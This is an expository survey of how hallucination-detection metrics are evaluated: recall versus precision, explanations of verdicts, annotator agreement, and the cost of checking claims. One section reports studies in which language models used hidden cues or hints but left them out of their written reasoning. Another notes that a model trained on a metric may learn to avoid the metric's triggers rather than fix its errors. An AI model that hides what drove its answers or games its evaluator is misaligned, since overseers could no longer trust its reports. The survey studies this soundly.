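There is a good argument that hallucination metrics should ignore omissions, because a hallucination is by definition something in the response. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) takes this view and instructs judges to class vague or incomplete answers as "incorrect, not hallucinations" unless they also contain something false. On this view, leaving out the number of beds makes a response less helpful, and a separate test should measure helpfulness.

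Deciding which facts a response should contain is also hard. If the user had asked only when Harbour Clinic opened, "It opened in 2011" would deserve full marks, not 1 out of 5. Fox and colleagues accept that a good medical note can leave out facts from the transcript. When they asked two leading models to grade the importance of the same details, the grades agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written grading guide, reached a kappa of 0.66.

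The argument is right about the definition, and precision is the right metric for a developer who wants to know whether a model invents things. But precision alone is a poor basis for choosing between models, because a model can score higher by saying less. Omissions can also be more common than hallucinations. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) counted the two separately in answers about mental health and found omissions in 13.2% of cases and hallucinations in 6.5%.

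Keeping the scores separate also shows why one of them changed. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a small model 63 research questions taken from real papers and treated the works each paper cited as the right sources. In the setting where the model saw 400 characters of each source, 45% of its cited claims were supported when it found the sources by searching, and it cited 40% of the right sources. When it was given the right sources, the figures were 37% and 63%. A comparison based only on precision, the share of cited claims that were supported, would therefore have ranked the search results above the right sources.

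### Measured and estimated recall

Researchers can measure recall when a fixed source or record contains everything relevant and somebody has decided which facts count. The clinic text, the timing data and the weather records meet this condition. So does a consultation transcript, but a clinician's reference note may not be a safe substitute for it. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

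For open questions, recall is an estimate that depends on the search. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents, extract facts from them, and have an LLM rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. They then give the more important facts more weight:

weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered ÷ total weight of all the facts

They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies and for a varied set of instructions, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The biography scores also look too low to be accurate. Precision was between 6% and 14%, whereas human checkers for FActScore found 58% of the facts supported in ChatGPT's biographies of the same 183 people. The models were different, but much of the gap is probably because the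 search found too little evidence, and any facts it missed would also be absent from the list used to measure recall.

Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of finding what a response omits, assuming that a given set of texts contains all the key information. The first builds a graph of entailments between facts, the second compares answers to questions about the texts, and the third asks an LLM for the missing facts in a single pass. In a manual check of 50 cases, the output was fully correct in 48% for the graph method, 66% for the question method and 88% for the single pass. The single pass gives less detail, and its accuracy varied more with the choice of LLM.

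The choice of method also changes the score. On 500 questions from an online forum, gpt-oss-120b, the model with the most complete answers, had a recall of 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the single pass. Dejl and colleagues think the question method produced a lower score because it divides the texts into more facts. A recall figure for an open question is therefore hard to interpret without the list of facts used to calculate it.

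## Does the metric's output justify its verdict?

Suppose a metric rejects the Harbour Clinic response because of the date 2016. An editor might want five different things from it, all of which could be called an explanation:

- **Location:** the error is the word "2016".
- **Evidence:** the source has the sentence "Dr Lena Ortiz has run it since 2019."
- **Type:** the source contradicts the date, whereas it simply doesn't mention the doubled staff.
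- **Reason:** Ortiz took charge three years later than the response claims.
- **Cause:** the mismatch in dates is what led the metric to reject the response.

It is hardest to show what caused the verdict. A metric could reject a claim because of an unusual phrase, and a language model asked to justify the rejection could still give the wrong date as a good reason. One test is to correct the date in the claim about Ortiz from 2016 to 2019 and run the metric again. If it still rejects the claim, something other than the date must also affect the verdict.

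The common kinds of output provide different parts of this:

| Output | Location | Evidence | Type | Reason | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.97 for the whole response | No | No | No | No | No |
| Flagged span: "2016" | Yes | No | If labelled | No | No |
| Failed claim: "Dr Lena Ortiz has led Harbour Clinic since 2016" | To the claim | If the tool keeps it | If labelled | No | In part |
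| Failed triple: (Dr Lena Ortiz, has run Harbour Clinic since, 2016) | To the triple | If the tool keeps it | If labelled | No | In part |
| Judge's written reason | Usually | If it quotes the source | Usually | Yes | No |

Failed claims and triples partly explain the final verdict because a fixed rule derives the verdict from them. In GraphEval, for example, one flagged triple is enough to fail the response. But the rule doesn't show why the entailment model rejected that triple.

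### A correct verdict with the wrong evidence

Metropolitansky and Larson give a hypothetical example of a metric that is right for the wrong reason. A sentence about Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser, says that he "has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", and an extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect." A search finds pages about John Miller, who designs buildings, and the checker marks the claim as supported. Other pages do support the original sentence, so the verdict is correct.

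Any accuracy measure that checks only verdicts would count this as a success, even though the evidence is about the wrong man.

The earlier section's test for missing context would catch this case, because the pages about John Miller don't support the full sentence. But adding context before the search doesn't always help. Sometimes a search for the short claim finds evidence that supports both versions, while a search for the longer one finds nothing that supports it.

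Separate verdicts can also expose the problem, as in the benchmark HalluHard, which judges a citation's reference and its content separately.

### Stating what would have been correct

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) describes a detector that shows which fact would have made the response correct. The paper cites research suggesting that people prefer explanations of why one thing is true rather than another.

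The method first uses an LLM to turn both the response and the evidence into triples. The evidence can be a source text or entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A program pairs each response triple with the most similar evidence triple, treats labels with similar meanings as the same, and calculates how similar the two graphs are. If the similarity is below a threshold, the program looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third. In the clinic example, it could pair the triple giving 2016 with one giving 2019. It then lists the necessary edits (delete 2016, add 2019), and GPT-4o mini writes them up as a paragraph.

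This should work well for the date, but not for the claim that Dr Ortiz doubled the staff. No source triple shares two parts with (Dr Lena Ortiz, doubled, the staff), so the program has nothing to contrast it with.

The similarity score comes from repeatedly combining each label in a graph with its neighbours' labels and counting how many of the results match. When no label repeats within a graph, this gives:

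similarity = matching labels over all rounds ÷ √(total labels in graph 1 × total labels in graph 2)

In an example from Haskins and Adams, both graphs list Paris as the capital of France, but one lists the euro as the currency and the other the franc. Each graph has five labels. Four match at the start, three after one round and two after the second, so the similarity is 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6. The real system uses five rounds. The third round would add one match and the last two none, lowering the similarity to 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The researchers set the threshold at 0.15 for the SummEval news summaries and 0.5 for QAGS-C, so the wrong currency would pass on SummEval and fail on QAGS-C.

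The verdict depends on the overall similarity of the graphs, while the explanation comes from a separate search for contradictions. A response could therefore fail because of many harmless differences in wording and then receive an explanation that cites only one contradictory date.

The method also raises many false alarms. Its balanced accuracy on SummEval was 76.1%, but only 28% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated according to the human labels. In ordinary use, most of its explanations would describe errors that people had not found.

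The test of explanation quality avoided these cases by using 20 summaries that people had rated 3 or lower for consistency on a 1-to-5 scale. Haskins and Adams report scores from 1 to 5 for detail, completeness, accuracy and reliability, and trustworthiness (how well evidence supports the explanation). They do not say who the raters were or how many took part.

| Consistency rating of the summary | Average explanation score |
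|---|---|
| 0–1 (most serious hallucinations) | 4.85 |
| 1–2 | 4.15 |
| 2–3 (least serious) | 3.15 |

The explanations' level of detail declined most. Haskins and Adams suggest this is because subtler hallucinations produce fewer conflicting triples to guide the explanation. If so, the explanations are best for obvious errors, which readers are most likely to notice without help.

One published explanation also shows the risk of letting a language model write up the edits. It lists two errors in a summary about the cricketer Ben Stokes. The first is a real error, a broken neck in place of a broken wrist. The second is that the summary places him at Kensington Oval when he was preparing for a match in Barbados. Kensington Oval is a cricket ground in Barbados, so this may not be an error.

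### Detectors that learn to explain

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give an explanation with each verdict. They first had DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for labelled claims. They kept an explanation only if DeepSeek had reached the right verdict and the explanation raised a small model's confidence in that verdict. They also filtered the examples for variety.

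After learning from these examples, FaithLens was trained further on new claims. It received one point for a correct verdict, another if a Llama 3.1 8B model not trained for the task reached the correct verdict when given the document, the claim and FaithLens's explanation, and a third for correct formatting.

Across 12 datasets, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4%, slightly above GPT-5.2 at 86.1%. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. FaithLens averaged 90.4 out of 100, compared with 94.4 for GPT-5.2 and 84.1 for GPT-4o. Without the novice-reader point, FaithLens's explanation score fell to 84.7, but its macro-F1 fell only to 85.7%.

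The choice of reader affected the explanation score, which was 86.5 when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced the novice during training. Si and colleagues suggest that a strong reader can ignore a bad explanation and still reach the right verdict, so bad explanations earn points too. But a novice is also easy to satisfy, and an explanation that said only "the claim is false", with no reason, might earn the point.

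The best argument for this kind of training is how FaithLens handles missing evidence, where there is no contradictory sentence to quote. In one example, a claim mentioned two US laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, but the Lanham Act wasn't in the document. OpenAI's o1 only reported that it was missing. FaithLens also listed laws that were in the document, such as the Truth in Lending Act, which made the gap easier to confirm. For the clinic, a similar explanation would list the source's information about Ortiz and note that none of it concerns staffing.

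The explanation scores warrant some caution. GPT-4.1 scored only explanations that came with correct verdicts, so the test missed the most dangerous case, a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict. It also rated the readability of its own explanations 99.8, while GPT-5 mini rated them 95.3. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) found that, for cases from the European Court of Human Rights, LLM judges had at best fair agreement with a legal expert about whether the selected passages justified an outcome. The study used only 30 documents, so even that agreement was uncertain.

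Si and colleagues also asked three students to compare FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples:

| | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for models that answer questions about images. The detectors were trained to mark each hallucinated passage, assign it one of 12 types, explain it and suggest a correction. To test the explanations, the researchers returned the full diagnosis to the model that had made the errors. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 81.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 33.0% to 50.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. More detailed feedback consistently raised accuracy more.

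This is good evidence that a diagnosis can be useful, even from a detector that often gets the type wrong (its macro-F1 for types was 51.7%). But some of the gain may have come from the suggested corrections, which could supply the right answer.

### Does a judge's reason reflect its decision?

An LLM judge's written reason can accurately describe the response without being the cause of the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on LLM judges that rationalise their verdicts, reviews earlier experiments on language models in general. The models often used hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of their written reasoning. Newer reasoning models also rarely disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

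Those experiments show that a sensible written reason is weak evidence of what caused a model's answer. They did not test hallucination judges, so they can't show how often a judge's stated reason differs from the real one. If a judge favours its own outputs, as the FACTS judges did slightly, its stated reason is unlikely to include this.

In hallucination detection, Si and colleagues report that asking LLMs to explain before giving a verdict had little or no effect on their accuracy. The models may have written explanations to fit verdicts they would have given anyway. Explaining first may also have changed many individual verdicts, with the improvements and mistakes cancelling out.

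FaithLens writes a chain of reasoning, then an explanation, then the verdict. GPT-4.1 scored the chain of reasoning at 75.5 as an explanation and the separate explanation at 90.4. The clearer text is therefore a second account, which FaithLens writes after it has worked through the problem.

Developers can test a judge's reason by changing the evidence it depends on. Suppose a judge labels the 2016 date "contradicted" and cites the source sentence about 2019. If the developer deletes that sentence, the label should change to "not mentioned", since nothing else in the source gives a starting date. If the label stays "contradicted", the judge must be relying on something other than the sentence it cited.

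Scores from simple calculations need less of this testing. When HalluGraph reports that 2016 has no match in the source, that missing match lowered the score, because the formula counts it. The user still has to trust the model that extracted the entities.

### Do people agree on where the error is?

Testing whether a metric locates errors correctly requires human labels, and people agree less about where an error is than about whether a response contains one. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a collection of responses for testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using documents supplied to it. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinations in each response. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of the marked spans of text.

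Some of these differences may be trivial, as when one annotator marks "2016" and another marks "since 2016". Others could matter more, as when one annotator marks "she doubled the staff" and another also includes "because".

RAGTruth's annotations can be quite informative. *LettuceDetect* (2025), which describes a detector trained on RAGTruth, reproduces an annotation of a response that has "highest 75%" where the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%". The annotation marks the wrong words, labels them "Evident Conflict", and shows the two versions side by side, so it provides the error's location and type, the evidence, and a reason. The other types are subtle conflict and the evident or subtle introduction of baseless information. An annotator might classify the doubled staff as baseless information.

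According to *CORTEX* (2026), RAGTruth appears to be the only public RAG benchmark with human labels precise enough to test detectors token by token. For a second dataset, which labeled only whole sentences, *CORTEX* counted every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In the clinic response, this would include the correct opening year, and a detector that marked only "2016" would lose points for not marking the rest of the sentence.

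*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides even fuller annotations for 660 difficult summaries by ten models. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, marked suspicious spans, explained most of them in notes, and could link them to passages in the source. They also separated "unwanted" hallucinations from "benign" ones, which are missing from the source but which general knowledge supports, and from "questionable" cases.

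Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators using only the worst label each person gave a summary. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.58 when they added questionable cases as a third category and counted benign ones as consistent. Alpha had been as low as 0 before the annotators discussed their disagreements. Two people who marked different spans as unwanted would count as agreeing, so these figures don't measure whether annotators agreed on where the unwanted text was.

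Bao and colleagues did not use the spans or notes to evaluate detectors either.

Even single sentences are hard to label accurately. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators working with long documents were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. Short texts may be easier to label. Annotators for *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) classified individual words in summaries as faithful, contradicted by the source, or unsupported, and reached a level of agreement conventionally considered substantial (a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80).

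Human labels can also make a correct explanation look wrong. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people label a summary faithful when most of it is faithful, even if the instructions require every sentence to be. Five open models scored each sentence in four collections of summaries. On two collections, the human labels matched the average sentence score better than they matched the lowest, and this was true for all five models. On the other two, it was true for three of the five.

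The researchers then found that all five models had flagged a sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator rechecked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed errors in 61 of them (78%). A metric that detected one of these errors and explained it perfectly would still be marked wrong under the original label.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

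None of the tests of KEA Explain, FaithLens or HalluScope measured whether people found more hallucinations with an explanation than without one. The students in the FaithLens study chose the explanation they thought was better, but people may prefer a fluent explanation and still miss an error it leaves out.

Explanations could even make matters worse. If a metric wrongly rejects the claim about 40 beds, an editor who sees only the label may check the source and keep the number, but a confidently worded explanation of the supposed mismatch might persuade the same editor to delete it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily, among the human factors that increase the risks from hallucinations. It also lists the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate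 how well they understand something.

An experiment could test whether justifying a verdict helps editors judge it or only makes them trust it more. Editors would review responses with known errors and see the verdict alone, with a source passage, or with a written reason. Some verdicts would be deliberately wrong. Researchers would record how many errors the editors corrected, how many correct claims they damaged, and how long they took. If written reasons made editors accept right and wrong verdicts equally often, the reasons would be raising trust without improving judgement.

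Showing the source passage would probably be safer than showing the metric's stated reason. For example, an editor who sees a source sentence about 2019 beside a claim about 2016 can confirm the mismatch in seconds, without relying on the metric's explanation.

### When a score is enough

A developer who only wants to rank models can reasonably argue that a metric's explanations don't matter if its scores are accurate. The developer doesn't need to read thousands of explanations to choose between two models, and individual mistakes can cancel out if they affect every model equally.

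FaithBench offers some support for this view. Its ranking of ten models by unwanted hallucinations was close to their order on Vectara's leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). Yet HHEM-2.1, one of Vectara's detectors, had a balanced accuracy of only 56% on FaithBench's difficult summaries. A detector can apparently be poor on hard cases and still help produce a useful ranking, though the leaderboard also includes easier summaries. Judges have improved since then, and the best one in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reached 84.0% on FaithBench.

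A model's ranking can depend on which types of error are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of the ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, but tied for seventh when they also counted questionable and benign ones. A company that wants helpful background in its summaries might prefer this model, while a court that wants only what is in the document would not.

Other uses need more than a score. To repair a response, an editor needs to know where the error is and what evidence the verdict is based on, and needs to know the type of error to choose the right fix. Someone reviewing a medical or legal document also needs evidence they can inspect, because even a correct verdict can be based on the wrong evidence, which they couldn't cite.

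What causes a verdict matters most when developers use the metric to train a model, because the model learns to avoid whatever triggers a rejection. If long sentences trigger the rejection but the metric's explanation cites wrong dates, the model may learn to write shorter sentences and keep the wrong dates.

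## What does it cost to check every claim?

Checking the Harbour Clinic response claim by claim against its source takes eight model calls, which cost almost nothing. A longer response needs more calls, and checking claims without a source adds the cost of searches.

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, describe this cost with five quantities:

- N is the number of sentences in the response.
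- w is the number of sentences the extractor reads at a time.
- M is the number of claims it extracts.
- p is the share of those claims that the metric checks against evidence.
- q is the number of searches for each checked claim.

The workload is then:

model calls = N ÷ w + p × M

searches = p × q × M

For the clinic response, N and w are both 2, M is 7 and p is 1, which gives the eight calls. The bill also depends on how much text goes into and comes out of each call:

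cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + searches × price per search

### Filling in the formula

While developing ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues measured these quantities on 380 responses from language models. The responses averaged 465 words and about 31 sentences, and GPT-4o-mini did the extracting and checking for SAFE and VeriScore:

| Average per response | SAFE | VeriScore |
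|---|---|---|
| Claims | 94.0 | 33.6 |
| Model calls | 125.0 | 45.3 |
| Searches | 94.0 | 33.6 |
| Input tokens | 35,907 | 26,845 |
| Output tokens | 23,000 | 3,916 |

SAFE's figures fit the formula, since 31 extraction calls and 94 verification calls add up to 125. SAFE produces nearly six times as much output as VeriScore, partly because it extracts more claims and partly because it generates written reasoning at every step.

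The SAFE figures probably understate what the full method needs. SAFE also rewrites each claim and checks its relevance, and *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as searching five times before each verdict. If each rewrite, relevance check, search and verdict takes one model call, 94 claims would need 470 searches and nearly 800 model calls.

VeriScore's figures fit less well. If it made one extraction call per sentence, it would make about 65 calls in total, not 45, so the version that Wang and colleagues ran probably skipped or grouped some sentences.

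### From tokens to money

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's most capable model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company that tracks these prices, the smallest model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50. CostBench's *All Serper Plans & Pricing* lists the search service that VeriScore uses at $50 for 50,000 searches, or a tenth of a cent each.

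At these prices, checking one 465-word response with VeriScore costs, in rounded figures:

| Model | Tokens | Searches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.5 cents | 3.4 cents | 3.8 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9.3 cents | 3.4 cents | 12.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.4 cents | 3.4 cents | 49.8 cents |

Tokens account for nearly all of the cost of checking claims with Astra. Luna's cost is 88% searches, so using a cheaper model there would save very little.

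These totals assume the newer models would use as many tokens as GPT-4o-mini did. A model that reasons at length before answering would use more.

Checking claims against a long source can be expensive if the metric resends the source with every claim. For a response that makes 200 claims about a 30,000-token contract, this would take 6 million input tokens, or $60 with Astra. OpenAI charges about a tenth of the normal price for input that it has recently processed and stored, which would reduce the bill to roughly $6. Sending the contract once to a single judge would cost about 30 cents, plus the cost of the output. GraphEval's single LLM call doesn't include the source.

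### Merging the steps

Rajendhran and colleagues built VeriFastScore to do VeriScore's extraction and verification in one pass. It uses each sentence of the response as a search query, so it can collect evidence before extracting claims. It then puts all the search extracts, about 4,000 tokens on average, into one prompt with the response. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task lists the claims and labels each one supported or unsupported.

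VeriFastScore was trained on about 8,900 responses labelled by VeriScore. It learned first from evidence found by searching for individual claims, then from a mixture that included evidence from searches for whole sentences, the only kind it has when in use. The training mattered, because GPT-4o with three worked examples of the same task produced scores that had a correlation of 0.33 with VeriScore's, compared with 0.80 for VeriFastScore. The best models of 2026 might do the task well without special training.

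VeriFastScore is better at ranking models than at identifying errors. Its average scores for 12 models correlated at 0.94 with VeriScore's. But VeriFastScore gave the same label to only 66% of the claims VeriScore found, gave a different label to 18%, and missed 15%.

One of the researchers also checked by hand 401 claims that VeriFastScore had extracted from 21 responses. About 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and in three quarters of those errors VeriFastScore had accepted a claim that the evidence did not support. It also missed claims in 29% of the responses. In half of those, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so an editor would have had no warning about errors near the beginning.

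Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall. The average times they give imply a smaller gain:

| Stage | VeriScore | VeriFastScore | Ratio of average times | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | 21.4 s | 13.5 s | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Extracting and verifying | 83.0 s | 9.5 s | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Total | 104.4 s | 23.0 s | 4.5 | 6.6 |

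All three reported speedups are higher than the ratios of the averages, possibly because the researchers calculated a speedup for each response and then averaged them. Suppose the time to check one response falls from 100 seconds to 10, and the time to check another falls from 100 to 50. The speedups are 10 and 2, which average 6, but the total time falls from 200 seconds to 60, a factor of 3.3. Someone planning to check thousands of responses cares about total time, so the ratio of averages, 4.5, is the more useful figure.

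Searching takes 59% of VeriFastScore's running time. Even if the model ran instantly, the method would still need 13.5 seconds per response, so it could be at most 7.7 times faster than VeriScore. It does save on search fees, because it searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, and the average test response had 14 sentences and 23 claims.

Wang and colleagues count 57 model calls per response for VeriFastScore, although it is designed to use one. They may be counting something other than complete passes through the model, but they report no token figures that could confirm this.

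Rajendhran and colleagues also tried a less computationally intensive version that gave a score without listing any claims. Its accuracy was 75% on the training data but only 45% on new responses, so they abandoned it.

### Skipping the search when the model is confident

FaStfact, Wan and colleagues' method, makes fewer extraction calls by giving the extractor many sentences at once. The number of claims also came closest to the human count when the extractor was given at least 28 sentences at a time, probably because the claims it had already listed were in its context.

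The extractor also judges each claim from memory in the same call. It labels the claim supported, non-supported or irrelevant, or, if less certain, likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure. FaStfact skips the search only if the label is one of the first three and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold.

FaStfact runs a web search for each of the remaining claims. It fetches the full pages, which average 7,054 words, while the short extracts VeriScore uses average 24. It then gives the checker only the passages most relevant to the claim.

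Wan and colleagues compared FaStfact with human judgements on 400 responses. The average score was 0.780 from FaStfact, 0.792 from humans, 0.899 from VeriScore and 0.960 from SAFE. FaStfact used 5,615 tokens per response, against 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE.

The averages match closely because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. FaStfact scored responses on biographies at 0.677, while people scored them at 0.522. On open-ended questions from the HelloBench collection, FaStfact gave 0.774 and people gave 0.889. Its individual verdicts also agreed least with human ones on biographies. A model that has little information about an obscure person may still assign high confidence to a plausible detail, and FaStfact would skip the search for such claims. The human lists of claims also appear to be corrected versions of FaStfact's own, which would favour it in the comparison.

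Wang and colleagues report less favourable results for FaStfact. They measured about 22,800 tokens per response, four times the original figure. With GPT-4o-mini, FaStfact covered between 73% and 90% of the verifiable sentences in five general collections, but only 33% and 18% in two scientific ones. It was still the cheapest method they measured, and it made fewer than five web requests per response.

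Checking claims without a search fails when a model is confidently wrong, as does SelfCheckGPT's repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. A checker trained on similar text may repeat the response's mistake about 2016, while a search could find the 2019 announcement.

### Checking complicated sentences more closely

ElementCheck starts with whole sentences and examines the parts only when a sentence looks complicated. It works as follows:

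1. A language model removes sentences that contain nothing verifiable and replaces pronouns with names in the rest.
2. It lists pairs of entities that each sentence explicitly connects, such as a clinic and its opening year. The pairs form a graph with no labels on the connections.
3. A search for the whole sentence returns ten short extracts.
4. If the graph is connected and its diameter is at most 3, the model checks the sentence as a whole. The diameter is the number of steps between the two entities that are furthest apart.
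5. Otherwise, the model checks each pair separately, with the full sentence still in view. One contradicted pair is enough to reject the sentence, and it passes if the evidence supports every pair.
6. If some pairs remain unresolved, the model groups them, writes a new claim for each group, searches again and checks the new claims.

The first sentence of the clinic response could give the pairs (Harbour Clinic, 2011), (Dr Lena Ortiz, Harbour Clinic) and (Dr Lena Ortiz, 2016). These pairs connect 2011 to 2016 in three steps, so ElementCheck would check the sentence as a whole.

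The second sentence links the clinic to 40 beds and 9,200 patients, the patients to 2023, and Ortiz to the staff. If the extractor also uses the word "because" to connect the patients to the staff, the beds are four steps from Ortiz. If it misses that connection, the graph splits into two parts. In both cases the sentence gets the closer check, where the model can still read "because" even if the graph omits it, a safeguard that GraphEval's triples lack.

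In the tests, 37% of sentences were complicated by this rule, mostly because their graphs were disconnected. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, with costs from the general collections and accuracy averaged over those and the two scientific ones:

| Method | Units checked | Model calls | Searches | Sentence coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 125.0 | 94.0 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
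| VeriScore | 33.6 | 45.3 | 33.6 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| FaStfact | 17.3 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 44.1% | 59.1% |

SAFE had the highest coverage and the highest computational cost, but its verdicts were only slightly better than chance. ElementCheck made 43% fewer calls and 37% fewer searches than VeriScore, but used only 17% fewer tokens because each call contained more text.

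Because the methods covered different sentences, Wang and colleagues also compared three of them on the 2,468 sentences that all three had covered, about half of the total:

| Method | Balanced accuracy, two labels | Balanced accuracy, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| FaStfact | 65.1% | 48.0% |

The two-label scheme classifies claims as supported or not supported. The three-label scheme also separates claims that the evidence contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts. ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at finding unsupported sentences, but ElementCheck was better at identifying why a sentence was unsupported. For someone who needs only a pass or fail, splitting every sentence into claims therefore required more computation without clearly improving accuracy. The methods also use different searches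 and prompts, so the result can't be attributed to splitting alone.

### What the graph contributes

Wang and colleagues removed parts of ElementCheck to see which ones mattered. With the graph switched off, they varied the evidence and whether the method searched again for unresolved parts. Balanced accuracy was:

| Evidence in the first search | No second search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 short extracts | 55.3% | 70.5% |
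| 20 short extracts | 53.9% | 67.0% |
| Passages from 5 full pages | 51.1% | 65.6% |

Money was much better spent on a targeted second search than on retrieving more text in the first. The second search raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points, while the extra text lowered it, perhaps because most of that text was irrelevant.

ElementCheck uses the graph to limit how often it runs that second search. The graph reduced the share of sentences that went through the extra check from 58.6% to 21.4%, while balanced accuracy stayed about the same, at 71.3%.

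But the graph was barely better than much simpler ways of choosing sentences. In another test, several rules each selected 37% of the sentences for a check of their separate pairs, with no second search. Choosing by graph gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with between 65.1% and 65.7% for choosing by sentence length, by number of entities or at random. Most of the saving may therefore come from examining fewer sentences closely, however the method chooses them. A random choice would also avoid the computation needed to build the graphs, although the closer check would still need the pairs for the sentences it examines.

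Adding false pairs to the graph lowered balanced accuracy to between 61% and 64%, while deleting up to half of the pairs changed it by less than a point. Two other language models classified 88% to 90% of ElementCheck's pairs as real connections, so some false pairs are already present in ordinary use.

### Checking a sample

A benchmark can judge a sample of claims instead of every one. HalluHard, from Fan and colleagues, tests models in conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and requires them to cite a source for each factual statement. To control the cost, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three fields, with three responses per conversation, and judged five randomly chosen claims per response. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each of those fields.

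The saving made a more thorough judge practical. For each claim, a language model plans a search and gets five results. If it judges the evidence insufficient, it can search up to four more times. At each step it can open sources in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF. The system selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5 mini gives separate verdicts on whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. Claims it can't settle go to a model that searches the web by itself.

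Checking the full text of a source matters because a real citation can be attached to a false statement. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A short search extract would confirm that the paper exists but might well not reveal the mistake. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with web search gave a faulty reference for 6% of claims, but 52% of its claims lacked support in the cited source.

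Two people independently judged more than 120 claims from ten responses, which took them around ten hours. The researchers then compared three automatic judges with the labels the two people had agreed on:

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
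| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge agreed best with people on content, but its lead over the OpenAI model was about four claims, which could be chance. In half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim. HalluHard's judge had a clearer advantage in price, at about a third of the OpenAI model's cost, and took roughly the same time. The searches for all ten responses cost $0.11.

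### What a sample can miss

Sampling is risky for anyone who needs to find the errors in one particular response. Take a response with 34 claims, VeriScore's average, of which two are false. The probability that a random sample of five misses both is:

(29 ÷ 34) × (28 ÷ 33) = 0.72

The first fraction is the chance that one false claim falls among the 29 unchecked claims, and the second is the chance that the other then falls among the remaining 28 unchecked places. Larger samples help slowly:

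| Claims checked | Chance of missing both errors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 17 | 24% |
| 23 | 10% |
| 34 | 0% |

An editor would have to check 23 of the 34 claims to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two errors, and could still miss the other. These figures also assume that the editor never makes mistakes.

The same sample of five works much better across many responses. Two false claims in 34 is an error rate of 5.9%. In any one response, the sample will usually give 0% or 20%, and both are wrong. But every claim has the same chance of selection, so the estimates that are too low and those that are too high balance out on average. With 1,500 claims from 300 such responses, and independent errors, the standard error is:

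√(0.059 × 0.941 ÷ 1,500) = 0.006

The estimate would therefore usually be within about 1.2 percentage points of the true rate, even with 85% of the claims unchecked.

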